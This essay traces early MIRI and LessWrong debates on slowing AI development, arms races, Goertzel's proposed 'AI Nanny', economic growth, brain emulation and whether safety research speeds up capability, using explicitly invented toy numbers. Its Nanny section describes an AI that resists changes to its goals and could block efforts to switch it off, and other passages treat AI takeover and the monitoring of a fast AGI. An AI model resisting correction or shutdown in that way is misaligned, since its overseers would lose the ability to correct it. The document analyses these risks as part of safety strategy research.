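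Readers of Muehlhauser's guide discussed whether AI could work the same way. One pointed out that consumers and governments set the level of safety for cars, aircraft and computers, and that manufacturers mostly meet their demands. Another replied that "mostly" would not be good enough for AGI, and a third expected AI projects to become dangerous before they had a product to sell. If so, regulators would have to inspect research laboratories and recognize dangerous experiments before anyone had seen one go wrong.

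John McGinnis, a law professor, opposed regulating AI in 2010. He thought governments could not verify what other countries were doing with ordinary computers, so restrictions would mainly hold back the countries that obeyed them. He wanted governments to fund research on friendly AI instead, which is close to the institute's position except for the public funding.

Muehlhauser did not take a side on regulation in the guide. He wrote that he knew of no group campaigning to regulate or ban AGI, so a donor who favoured either had no group to fund.

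### The institute's reasons against a halt

Muehlhauser objected to a ban in one sentence of the guide, doubting that people who wanted to give up AI or computing could overcome the economic and military incentives to continue. A company can make money from better AI, and a state that stops developing it has to worry about states that haven't.

Muehlhauser's online book, *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, adds a second reason. He wrote there that AI is coming "provided that scientific progress continues". The only stable future he mentioned in which humanity survives and science stops was a worldwide dictatorship, which he thought unlikely. He cited the economist Bryan Caplan, who had estimated a roughly 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last for another thousand. Muehlhauser's account suggests that a permanent halt would probably require a dictatorship,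 though he did not say so outright.

Both are reasons to think that a halt would fail, not that a successful halt would be bad, and the institute's researchers said they would welcome a delay. Muehlhauser had told Pei Wang that capability research should slow down. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, a LessWrong post of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote "I wish I had more time, not less" for work on Friendly AI. He would have preferred dangerous AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

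Muehlhauser's reasons are much stronger against a permanent halt than against a temporary one. People would have to enforce a permanent ban for ever, and a single violation might defeat it. But differential intellectual progress only requires a delay long enough for safety research to finish. In the earlier model with invented numbers, safety research finished first once 20 of the 50 capability researchers stopped, so a ban could work even if most researchers ignored it. However, those who ignored it would probably be the least cautious, so the ban might also make the field less cautious overall.

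In these years MIRI's staff were looking for ways to slow AI down that were smaller than the halt MIRI eventually called for. Yudkowsky noted in the comments on his post that anything that took money away from AI in particular would help without making the world poorer. One reader wondered whether a book discrediting the dangerous approaches could bring on another "AI winter", a period when funders lose interest in AI. The 1969 book *Perceptrons* had turned researchers away from neural networks for a surprisingly long time, but the reader thought a repeat unlikely.

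Yudkowsky also said he would consider trusting a government to run a secret programme with thousands of researchers, like the wartime atomic bomb project, if that government had a long record of competence and its officials really understood the danger. Many more people could then work on safety without leaking ideas that would help someone build a dangerous AI. He usually regarded this as politically impossible.

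### Arms races

Shulman examined the military side of the problem in a 2009 conference paper, "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions". A race between states is dangerous because the side that spends less time on safety is more likely to finish first. But an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy the country that built it, so the rivals have a common interest in safety that they lack in most arms races.

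Whether this common interest is strong enough depends on how much each side fears losing. Suppose two rival states can each be careful or hurry. If both are careful, the chance of disaster is 10%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If only one hurries, the chance of disaster is 30%, and otherwise the state that hurried wins 80% of the time. If both hurry, the chance of disaster is 40%, and otherwise each is again equally likely to win. Winning is worth 100 to a state and disaster is worth 0. The table shows the average result for one state, depending on how bad it would be to lose to a rival whose AI is safe. All the numbers are invented.

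| Value of losing safely | Both careful | Hurry alone | Careful alone | Both hurry | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 56 | 14 | 30 | Hurry, whatever the rival does |
| 50 | 68 | 63 | 42 | 45 | Do the same as the rival |
| 80 | 81 | 67 | 59 | 54 | Be careful, whatever the rival does |

In the first row, a state that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction should hurry even if its rival is careful, although both would be better off if neither hurried. A treaty would need penalties large enough to deter cheating. In the second row, each state is willing to be careful as long as it knows the other is, so reliable inspections might be enough. In the last row, the states don't need a treaty.

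The military incentives Muehlhauser mentioned can change. Two governments would have less reason to race if they trusted each other to share the benefits of AI, or if they believed the risk of disaster was high. Inspections are harder, since a building that houses a secret AI project may look like any other building full of computers.

### Scientists who gave up dangerous research

A ban would also be easier to enforce if researchers wanted to stop, so the institute's 2012 study of scientists who had abandoned dangerous work was relevant to enforcement too.

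In 2015 MIRI published two case studies by the researcher Katja Grace about scientists who tried to limit the dangers of research in their own fields. The first is about Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He kept his patent on it secret, and before the Second World War he tried to persuade other physicists not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. A group in Paris published anyway, but American physicists later agreed to hold back important findings. The second is about the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining the DNA of different organisms, after some leaders of the field had asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments.

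Scientists in both cases restrained themselves for a while without a world government, which is some evidence that research can be slowed. But neither group gave up its field. Szilard later helped start the American bomb project, and the biologists resumed their experiments under the new rules. There were also few enough experts that a few respected people could reach most of them, and the biologists had little to lose from a short delay. AI researchers in 2012 were far more numerous, and many worked for companies.

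### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel thought a machine might be able to enforce a delay that people could not. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he suggested that some form of "AI Nanny" might be the best way to reach a singularity that fits human values. He made the academic case the following year in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, with access to surveillance systems around the world. It would prevent anyone from building a much more powerful AI, either forever or until humanity better understood how to do so safely.

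The proposal's main attraction is that it addresses the incentives Muehlhauser thought would defeat a ban. Even if states and companies wanted to continue, the Nanny could find their projects and stop them. It could also protect people from other dangerous technologies while they worked through the philosophy without rushing. Goertzel acknowledged that building it would be risky, but thought it might be less risky than letting technology develop without control.

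Muehlhauser and Salamon replied in their 2012 chapter. According to *Nanny AI*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. The reason is easiest to see from the features that Goertzel wanted it to have:

- The Nanny would respect humanity's extrapolated desires, which raises the same unsolved problem as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.
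- It would reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, but it would also strongly resist changes to them. Its programmers would have to define the difference between correcting a misunderstanding and changing a goal.
- It would prevent any technology that might hinder it. If its goals were slightly wrong, this could include whatever people tried to build in order to switch it off.
- It would hand over control to another AI at a set time. Most agents can pursue their goals better if they stay in control, so the Nanny would have to want to give up its power, and somebody would still have to make the next AI safe.

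Goertzel's design avoids some of the difficulty. A Nanny that rarely changed its own program would have less need to prove that its successors were trustworthy, the problem Yudkowsky was working on. It might also manage with a rougher idea of what is good, because it would only have to keep the world reasonably safe for a limited time. But it would need enough power to overrule every government, and a mistake by a machine that powerful could be permanent. The institute's claim that a Nanny is nearly as hard to build as a Friendly AI is therefore convincing on human values and correction, but less so on self-improvement.

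### The case for building AGI sooner

Goertzel proposed a way to delay the singularity while also arguing that people should build AGI as soon as they could. The two proposals are compatible, since a Nanny would itself be an AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) did not expect anyone to find a method that guaranteed a friendly AI, but they offered nine ways to improve the odds. The ninth was to develop AGI sooner, and others included teaching an AGI ethics in stages and keeping people closely involved in its first improvements to itself.

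Their reason was that the tools keep getting better. With faster computers, better programming languages and more trained developers, the same idea for an AGI will take less time to carry out in 20 years than it does today. People who want AGI to develop slowly enough to study should therefore start while the tools are still poor. For example, if computers become twice as powerful for the same price every two years, an AGI built 20 years earlier has about a thousandth of the computing power. Its makers might be able to watch it learn over several years, whereas the later AGI might pass through the same stages in a day.

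Goertzel and Pitt thought this was safe because AGI was advancing so slowly that it was "in no danger of outpacing associated ethical theorizing". Muehlhauser believed the opposite, but neither side measured the two rates of progress. They also disagreed about what the theorising had to achieve. Goertzel and Pitt wanted it to improve the odds of a good outcome, while Muehlhauser wanted it to solve problems that nobody had yet stated precisely.

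The argument about tools is a good one, but it supports slower hardware at least as well as faster AGI. Yudkowsky made this point when a reader asked about a world where computing power grew by only 4% or 5% a year. He thought such a world would have a much better chance of survival, because its first AGI would have to run on weak machines. Building AGI sooner would also mean running it on weak machines, but it would give people less time, whereas slower hardware would give them more. Goertzel and Pitt could answer that a few researchers can decide to start work on AGI but cannot slow the chip industry.

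### Yudkowsky on slower economic growth

Yudkowsky's post was mainly about the whole economy. He had grown up believing that economic growth had caused much of the improvement in human life since the Middle Ages, and he still thought this was right if technology would keep improving steadily. But if the future depended on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI, he suspected that slower growth would be better.

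Growth provides more money and more researchers for both sides, but Yudkowsky argued that people who did not care about safety could make better use of the extra researchers. He expected Friendly AI to depend on a long series of mathematical insights, each building on the one before. People who did not care about safety could put an AI together from many separate parts, with different teams working on them at the same time. They would also benefit more from raw computing power.

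To show the effect in the earlier model, suppose that safety research consists of seven steps that must be done one after another, each taking at least five years. Safety then needs at least 35 years, however many people work on it. It still needs 600 researcher-years in total, and capability still needs 2,000.

| | Safety staff | Capability staff | Years to safety | Years to capability | Finishes first |
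|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 20 | 50 | 35 | 40 | Safety |
| Both staffs grow by 20% | 24 | 60 | 35 | 33 | Capability |
| Safety staff then doubles | 48 | 60 | 35 | 33 | Capability |
| Capability staff returns to 50 | 24 | 50 | 35 | 40 | Safety |

Equal growth in capability and safety research turns a safe outcome into an unsafe one. Once there are 60 capability researchers, hiring more safety researchers doesn't help, even if there are thousands of them. Only slowing capability research helps, and a small cut from 60 researchers to 57 is enough, because their work would then take just over 35 years.

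Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a good person should take opportunities to help economic growth or avoid them. He had been thinking of writing about ways to improve a country's economy, such as a network of electric self-driving cars, but felt some inhibition about promoting something that would make everyone worse off if it succeeded. He did not propose deliberately damaging the economy, which he thought would be risky and achieve very little.

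He also anticipated the objections that growth gives altruists more money for Friendly AI and that it might bring forward technology for making people more intelligent. But growth also speeds up unfriendly AI, so counting only the benefits will always favour growth.

### Objections to the growth argument

Grace (2013), in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect. Grace reasoned that unless the population also grows, a richer economy does not have many more researchers, but each gets more done because conveniences such as self-driving cars leave more time for work. One person can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done in parallel, which favours research that depends on long chains of insight.

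In the model, 20% growth would then make everyone 20% faster without adding researchers. Safety would take 29 years instead of 35, and capability 33 instead of 40, so safety would still finish first. The dispute therefore depends on whether growth adds researchers or makes each one faster. Grace's examples involve saving time on driving and coffee, but the slow part of mathematical research is often thinking. She acknowledged that one could argue that growth speeds up many activities but not people's ability to think and prepare, though she did not find this obvious.

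Wei Dai argued for slower economic growth in a way that does not depend on a fixed sequence of steps. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000. People do ten units a year on the first and one on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Friendly AI is only 5% finished in either case, but the slower world has 65 more years in which something might change. For example, more people might come to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky added that the movement concerned with the problem was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter thought this was the strongest argument against growth, but pointed out that the movement might also grow more slowly in a poorer world.

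The longest exchange was with Paul Christiano. He counted five claims that all had to be true for Yudkowsky's argument to matter, including that AI would arrive quite soon and that the length of the chain of insights was the main difficulty. He gave none a probability above one half and put the chance that all were true below 1%. He roughly calculated that a year with 1% higher productivity would make the future about 0.00002% worse through this effect, so almost any other effect of growth would matter more.

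Yudkowsky objected that people can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough conditions. He thought one of Christiano's claims was irrelevant and two others were the same claim. For the three that remained, he gave odds in favor of 5 to 10 to 1, 2 to 4 to 1, and at least 10 to 1. The corresponding probabilities multiply to at least 50%. The disagreement was therefore much too large for a better estimate of economic growth to settle. Much of it was about whether a single AI project could suddenly become far more powerful than the rest of the world, which Christiano thought unlikely.

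Christiano also suggested that growth is good because it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including science, education and better government. It does not speed up wars and accidents to the same extent, so a faster-growing world should go through fewer wars before it reaches any particular technology. A country at war is also more likely to run an AI that it knows to be unsafe. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine that the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, and found it hard to see how that would leave people better prepared for AI, since they would have had less time to think.

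In a later discussion, *Existential risk and economic growth*, a commenter compared the choice between fast and slow growth to the choice between running and walking in the rain. Running keeps you drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops are hanging motionless in the air, you hit the same number at any speed. Wars and natural disasters are more like falling rain, because they can happen in any year. Dangerous inventions are more like hanging drops, because people meet each one once, however fast they get there. Yudkowsky also argued that people may need time to develop protection against such inventions.

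Other readers doubted that economic growth was the right measure. Research is such a small part of the economy that the two can move in opposite directions, as they might in a cold war between the United States and China, which would slow growth but speed up military technology. Yudkowsky agreed that almost any other influence on research could outweigh growth. Computing had also kept advancing quickly while the rest of the economy did badly, so a recession might not delay AI much. One commenter expected richer societies to spend proportionally more on work with no immediate payoff, such as safety research. Another suspected that researchers tend to see their own field as a long chain of insights and other fields as work that is easy to divide up.

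Wei Dai had assumed without much thought that slower growth was better, and he said after the discussion that he should perhaps be less certain. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question the conclusion too, though he had not rejected it.

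## Brain emulation and enhanced humans as routes to safer AI

Economic growth speeds up nearly all research together, so it is an imprecise way to influence which technology comes first. Bostrom's differential technological development calls for choosing between particular technologies. One such choice was whether to speed up whole brain emulation so that it would arrive before anyone built an AGI from scratch, which the Singularity Institute examined in unusual detail. In 2009, most participants at one of its workshops thought emulation was the safer route. In 2011, a group made up mostly of its staff concluded that nobody should speed it up.

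### How to emulate a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the requirements after a workshop at Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing. There are three main steps:

1. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and scan them in enough detail to follow the thinnest connections between cells.
2. Software corrects the images, traces each neuron through them, and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. It then estimates how each cell and synapse behaves.
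3. A computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings.

The workshop's consensus was that the scan would have to distinguish blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A 1.3-litre brain contains about 10^21 such blocks, so an image with one byte per block would fill a billion one-terabyte drives.

Emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that details below some size don't affect what the brain does. A program can imitate an old computer by reproducing what its processor does to the stored data, without modelling the electrons. Emulation is feasible only if the brain has a similar level, perhaps at the synapse, so that a model can leave out everything smaller. Most of the specialists thought a model of neurons' connections, signals and chemistry would be enough, but two suspected that early emulations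 would need the states of individual protein complexes.

To emulate a brain, researchers would need a list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They would not have to know why that arrangement produces intelligence, just as a person can copy out a book in a language they cannot read. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that in practice researchers would also need some theory of how the brain works, to know which data matter and to test the model.

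That theory could be useful long before anyone had emulated a person. Sandberg and Bostrom listed "neuromorphic engineering based on partial results" among the benefits of the research, with AI as one application. The makers of a neuromorphic AI might learn how the brain plans or recognises patterns, and build a system that does the same without any particular person's memories, loyalties or conscience. The roadmap similarly distinguishes emulating a generic human brain from emulating an individual who keeps most of their memories and skills. The institute's hopes for safety depended mainly on emulating individuals.

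### The case for emulating people first

Salamon and Shulman developed the argument for emulation together, and Salamon presented it at a 2011 conference on AGI. MIRI (2014) later released the recording. Salamon began *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* by saying that emulations are "a relatively known quantity". An emulated person would already care about roughly what people care about.

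Salamon's earlier abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, gave three ways emulation could help. The first is that people could use existing knowledge of human psychology to prepare, choosing suitable candidates and designing institutions for them before the technology was ready. Once it was, they could test the same saved copy of a person in many different situations. In the talk, Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every cell. She called the comparison dystopian and thought moral objections might prevent anything of the kind.

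Second, emulated humans could help monitor an AGI. An AGI that thinks a thousand times faster than its human overseers does nearly three years of thinking in a day. Emulated overseers on similar hardware could keep up with it, and could copy themselves if there was too much to watch.

The third is that emulated researchers would have more time to think for each unit of computing power. Yudkowsky used to joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Much of the drop comes from faster computers, which let people succeed by trial and error at things they do not understand. But an emulated person thinks faster as computers get faster, so from their point of view the computers never speed up. Salamon expected this to favour theoretical understanding over brute force.

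Emulation might also make an arms race less dangerous. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. With a similar lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, a country would have four thousand years of thinking time before its rival caught up. The talk's argument depends on the leading country spending that time on safety, but it might instead use its emulated researchers to build an AGI within a week.

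Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already described groups of related emulations whose members would let themselves be deleted for the sake of the group. Such a group could staff a police force with copies of one carefully tested person, and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values.

Two such groups could also enforce a treaty, even if they distrusted each other. Each would contribute copies to a joint team of inspectors, and every inspector would have its own way of raising the alarm. Afterwards the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state, so they could not take military secrets home. This would solve a general problem with AI treaties, which is that a country may refuse inspections because it fears spies.

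The neuroscientist Randal Koene wanted emulation for a different reason. *The future cometh* (2011), an article about that year's Singularity Summit, describes him as leading the effort to move minds from the brain to other hardware. In a 2012 chapter in the same volume as Muehlhauser and Salamon's, Koene argued that nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI and that the global cooperation it required was unrealistic. He thought people should instead acquire the advantages machines have, so that no AI could easily surpass them. This would make emulation a substitute for Friendly AI, whereas Salamon saw it as a step toward building one.

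### The case against hurrying

Salamon did not think a world of emulations would last. If human researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so emulation would lead either to AGI or to a permanent end to research. Emulations would also be dangerous. A dictator could restore officials to a saved copy whenever their loyalty weakened, and a single group of copies might take over the world by hacking or by outcompeting everyone else.

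Shulman makes the same point about his superorganisms, because a police force that never changes its values could protect a democracy or a permanent tyranny. Competition might favour the worst groups. In one of his examples, a country can destroy its rival but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would be horrified, but a superorganism might accept the loss because it could replace the dead with new copies after rebuilding the hardware. Shulman therefore wanted people to choose and test the first emulations very carefully, as they would greatly influence all later ones.

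Some of these dangers depend on computer security, because anyone who broke into a computer holding an emulation could steal the emulated person and run as many copies as they liked. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that developing emulation openly would make it safer if people can keep the computers secure, but could make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favoured open development.

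The institute's main worry was that nobody would complete an emulation. Progress requires better computers, brain imaging and models of neurons, and Salamon pointed out that all three also speed up neuromorphic AI, which is based on the brain. She said she was most uncertain about whether people could make emulation come first. Eth notes in a 2017 comparison of the routes to AGI that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe. It would be messier than an AI designed from scratch and would lack the human values of an emulation.

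*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the worry as a dilemma. If a partial understanding of the brain isn't powerful, it is still a long way from emulation, and if it is powerful, AI developers will probably use it. This argument doesn't hold for all emulation research. Better methods of preserving and slicing tissue, for example, could bring emulation much closer without revealing how to build a mind. Eth looked for technologies of this kind and recommended nanoscale probes for recording inside the brain, arguing that emulation needs such detail and neuromorphic AI probably does not.

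Robin Hanson also distinguished between the inputs but reached a different conclusion from the institute's. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, a blog post of December 2011, he most favoured speeding up cell models, favoured speeding up scanning less strongly, and weakly favoured delaying computing. One advantage of this order is that the change would be gradual, because the first emulations will be slow, expensive and few if computing arrives last. If cell models come last, as Salamon thought likely, there may already be enough cheap hardware for billions of copies. Hanson gave less weight to the institute's fears because he thought it unlikely that one machine would suddenly take over the world.

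### From the 2009 poll to the 2011 workshop

The evidence for the institute's early preference is an informal poll at a workshop that accompanied the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to Salamon's abstract, the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. One participant recalled that the only dissenters were people trying to build AGI. They may have disagreed because they knew more about AGI or because they had a personal interest in it, and a poll of a few invited guests cannot show which.

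At a workshop after the 2011 Summit, most of the institute's staff and a few others discussed brain emulation for more than ten hours over two days. They gave probabilities for various outcomes and published a short report. They thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation. The other considerations did not clearly favour or oppose accelerating emulation, so the group used timing as the "tiebreaker". Work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence forward, and less time to prepare seemed to make a good outcome less likely. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation-related technology.

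LessWrong readers discussed the report in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Wei Dai asked whether the argument about timing applied equally to AI designed from scratch. Muehlhauser replied that it did, and that the institute already recommended slowing such AI. He also agreed that people should perhaps speed up work on particular topics within emulation.

The two groups had answered different questions, so the workshop did not exactly reverse the poll's result. People can hope that emulation comes first and still oppose funding it because they expect the money to produce something else.

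The following calculation uses the workshop's estimate of a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch comes first. It assumes a 30% chance if emulation comes first and 5% if neuromorphic AI does, both invented figures. It also assumes that extra money for brain research takes 10 percentage points from the probability that AI designed from scratch comes first and divides them between the other two. Each point that goes to emulation raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.16 percentage points, and each that goes to neuromorphic AI lowers it by 0.09. The extra money therefore raises the chance of a good outcome if emulation gets at least four of the ten points and lowers it if emulation gets three or fewer.

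Few people in the discussion were qualified to estimate that division. One reader noticed that none of the participants appeared to be an academic neuroscientist. This was a serious gap, because Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute reported that the people who knew most about neurobiology generally thought it hardest to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation, and those who knew least thought it easiest. A commenter on his report similarly objected that someone who understands neurons might be about as far from building a brain-like AI as someone who understands transistors is from building any other kind. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, have evolved to produce intelligence, and that the brain also shows how to connect them.

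Armstrong also described a weak consensus in favour of emulation at his own institute, whose researchers knew the same arguments. He thought emulation would make Friendly AI far easier, since people could tell an AI to do whatever a particular emulated person would recommend after a thousand years of thought. By 2014 an academic project manager there described a widespread consensus for slowing all AI research, and said that emulations might be less safe than AI with a mathematical design. Ten hours of discussion among a dozen or so like-minded people can reveal new considerations, but it is very weak evidence about which technology will come first.

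In the discussion, Wei Dai thought that safety researchers would have a fairer chance after emulation, and that a group with the best emulations would have no urgent reason to build an AGI. Another commenter made a better argument against relying on emulation than the one about timing, pointing out that it also gives more time to people trying to build an AGI without making it safe. If both sides work a thousand times faster, the same side still finishes first. To gain an advantage, safety researchers would have to control most of the emulations, which seemed no easier than solving Friendly AI beforehand.

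The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, showed how hard it was to support emulation alone. The project aimed to simulate the human brain in biological detail, but one of Muehlhauser's readers noticed that it did not plan to scan any particular person, and that its advertised benefits included brain-like computing and robots. By the institute's reasoning, it was a large investment in the wrong technology, even though brain simulation sounded similar to emulation.

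### Making people more intelligent

Biological enhancement could also produce better safety researchers without scanning a brain. Muehlhauser once thought the harder parts of Friendly AI might require enhanced humans. He was more sceptical by September 2013, when he wrote a quick post about intelligence amplification (raising human intelligence through genetics, drugs or other methods).

The main argument for intelligence amplification is that Friendly AI may be too hard for anyone alive. It might take a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 might be able to build an unfriendly AI with a few more decades of trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted this, and thought the second group could solve Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and did not have to race anyone. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of philosophical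 skill or rationality, and he was not confident that either improves much with IQ above about 140.

A reader replied that the more important question was how often a team would be right when it believed it had succeeded. A team that knows it has failed can keep working, but one that wrongly thinks its AI is safe will switch it on. More intelligent researchers might help mainly by noticing such mistakes, which is a good reason to want them even if ordinary researchers could eventually find the answer.

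Muehlhauser's biggest concern about intelligence enhancement was that everyone would use it. Smarter people would speed up economic growth and science in general, and he leaned towards Yudkowsky's view that slower growth improved the chances of Friendly AI. He thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the technology secret so that only safety researchers could use it. He could imagine it staying with them only if it had a terrible side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only people devoted to Friendly AI would accept.

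In the earlier model, safety research needs 60 years and capability research 40. If amplification doubles everyone's productivity, capability research still finishes first, after 20 years. But if amplification triples productivity in safety research, which may depend more on deep insight, and raises it by only 50% in capability research, safety would take 20 years and capability about 27. Shulman had suggested to Muehlhauser that amplification would have an effect in this direction by making designers' understanding matter more relative to hardware in AI development. Muehlhauser agreed but doubted that the effect was large enough to change the outcome.

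### Emulation and enhancement since then

AI has advanced far faster than emulation. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked people at an Oxford conference what form the first human-level machine intelligence would most likely take. Of the 32 who answered, eight chose emulation, 12 chose AI inspired by the brain, and 12 chose AI designed from scratch. Today's leading systems do not fit neatly into these categories. They are neural networks, which were originally inspired by neurons but, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains, do not reproduce the brain's architecture. Companies built them without a detailed map of anyone's brain, so the danger workshop participants feared most, an AI made from the partial results of emulation research, has not been the main one.

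Sandberg's 2014 paper *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* still described emulation as far outside the capabilities of the time. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's whole brain. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, this took hundreds of scientists six years, with help from AI tools and volunteers, and researchers expect mapping a mouse's brain to take another 10 to 15 years. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. A wiring map is also only part of an emulation. According to Asimov Press, a model would also need to include cells other than neurons, and systems such as hormones that change how neurons behave.

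By 2023, people who worked on emulation were already planning for the possibility that it would arrive too late. The programme of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* includes a talk on uploading people if powerful AI is only ten years away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a more recent memo, concludes that investing in emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective. By its rough estimate, $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. Nearly all of this reduction comes from a future in which emulation greatly reduces the risk and a worldwide moratorium on AI lasts long enough for emulation to mature.

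Yudkowsky and MIRI have come to favour human enhancement for a similar purpose. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and suggest using the time to make some humans intelligent enough to solve the problem. They think researchers are unlikely to solve it without enhancement. Muehlhauser's estimate of 50 to 150 years was more hopeful, but it also assumed that nobody was racing to build AI.

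Halting AI work before enhancing people answers part of Muehlhauser's objection, because smarter people could not speed up AI as easily if governments had forbidden it. But any method that starts with embryos needs about 20 years to produce an adult researcher, so the halt would have to last at least that long. By the logic of Yudkowsky's old joke about mad science, the halt would also become harder to enforce as enhancement succeeded, because more people would be clever enough to build a dangerous AI with whatever computers they could still get.

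## Whether safety research can advance without advancing AI capability

The institute's staff opposed speeding up brain emulation mainly because they expected the research to help people build AI based on the brain. The same objection applies to the institute's own research. Differential intellectual progress only works if people can advance safety research without advancing capability research just as much. If every safety result also helped someone build an unsafe AI, funding safety research would speed up the development of unsafe AI as well as the work to prevent it.

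In *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser admitted that most of the work he had listed on safe architectures would bring people closer to both friendly and unfriendly AI, and would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to build. Any powerful AI needs a sound way to make decisions and an accurate picture of the world, whatever its goals. Someone who did not care about friendliness could use the results of this work immediately, while the makers of a friendly AI would still have to work out its goals.

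He answered, citing Daniel Dewey, that nobody can build a friendly AI without this work, so if nobody does it, only unfriendly AI is possible. That is a good reason to do the work eventually, but it doesn't show that anyone should do it now or publish it.

### Wei Dai's reasons for stopping

Wei Dai had proposed a decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. In March 2012, in the discussion of the workshop report on brain emulation, he wrote that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. The only safe topics he could see were ethics and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and how people make progress on them. He did not think extra money or staff would do much for either.

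Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied that decision theory cannot be separated from the theory of Friendly AI. To give an AI human preferences, people have to know what a preference is and where in a person to find it. Nesov thought that a precise account of what it means to decide, believe or observe something made such questions clearer. He wrote that "we lose automatically" if everyone stops developing the theory.

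Wei Dai answered that Friendly AI involved so many other problems that its chance of success was tiny even if someone solved decision theory completely. He thought the chance would improve once emulated or enhanced humans could work on it. Even a small increase in the probability that unfriendly AI came first would therefore outweigh the benefit of the research. He wanted to pause the work until emulation or enhancement was close, or until AI designed from scratch proved so much easier that there was no time to wait.

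Nesov saw less value in waiting, because a world that has avoided disaster so far can still suffer one later, whereas a working Friendly AI would end the danger. He preferred a small chance of lasting success to a slightly later disaster. He also thought too few people were involved for their silence to slow anyone down.

Wei Dai disagreed, because those few people were a large share of everyone trying to get decision theory right for AI. His example was AIXI, a mathematical design for a general-purpose agent. He suspected that it would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and that the people trying to build a practical version had not noticed. If so, publishing a correction might help them succeed.

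Wei Dai and Muehlhauser returned to the question in 2013, after MIRI had begun to hold mathematical workshops. Wei Dai thought the workshops might do more harm by bringing AGI closer than good by advancing Friendly AI. Muehlhauser thought a non-profit was unlikely to speed up AGI meaningfully. Based on headcount alone, he was right. If ten people worked on safety and 5,000 on capability, and all of the safety work also counted as capability research, the ten would add 0.2% to the total. An AGI otherwise due in 40 years would arrive about a month early.

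Wei Dai was more worried about the people MIRI would attract. Researchers who came for the mathematics of Friendly AI might keep working on a problem after it turned out to be useful for AGI in general, or might find that it depended on an unsolved capability problem and switch to that. Their papers would draw in others who cared only about the mathematics. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided the work was too dangerous. Muehlhauser said he understood the worry and passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it in person.

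Muehlhauser also asked Wei Dai whether he would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort to one with 40. If partial safety is worth having, safety research can do some good even when capability research finishes first. Wei Dai was not sure that partial safety is worth having, because an AI with almost the right goals might care about minds but make them suffer, which could be worse than an AI indifferent to them. Muehlhauser accepted this as a real possibility and expected work on Friendly AI to show how likely it was.

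### How much spillover the strategy can tolerate

The earlier model of the race, with its invented numbers, can include this overlap. Let the spillover, *k*, be the number of researcher-years of capability work that one researcher-year of safety work also completes. At *k* = 0.5, two safety researchers advance capability as much as one capability researcher does. The other symbols are:

- *S*, the researcher-years that safety needs (600);
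- *C*, the researcher-years that capability needs (2,000);
- *s*, the number of safety researchers (20);
- *c*, the number of capability researchers (50).

Safety takes *S*/*s* years. The two groups together complete *c* + *ks* researcher-years of capability work each year, so capability takes *C*/(*c* + *ks*) years. Safety finishes first if

*S*/*s* < *C*/(*c* + *ks*).

Multiplying both sides by *s*(*c* + *ks*) gives *S*(*c* + *ks*) < *Cs*. Collecting the terms that contain *s* on one side gives

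*s*(*C* − *kS*) > *cS*.

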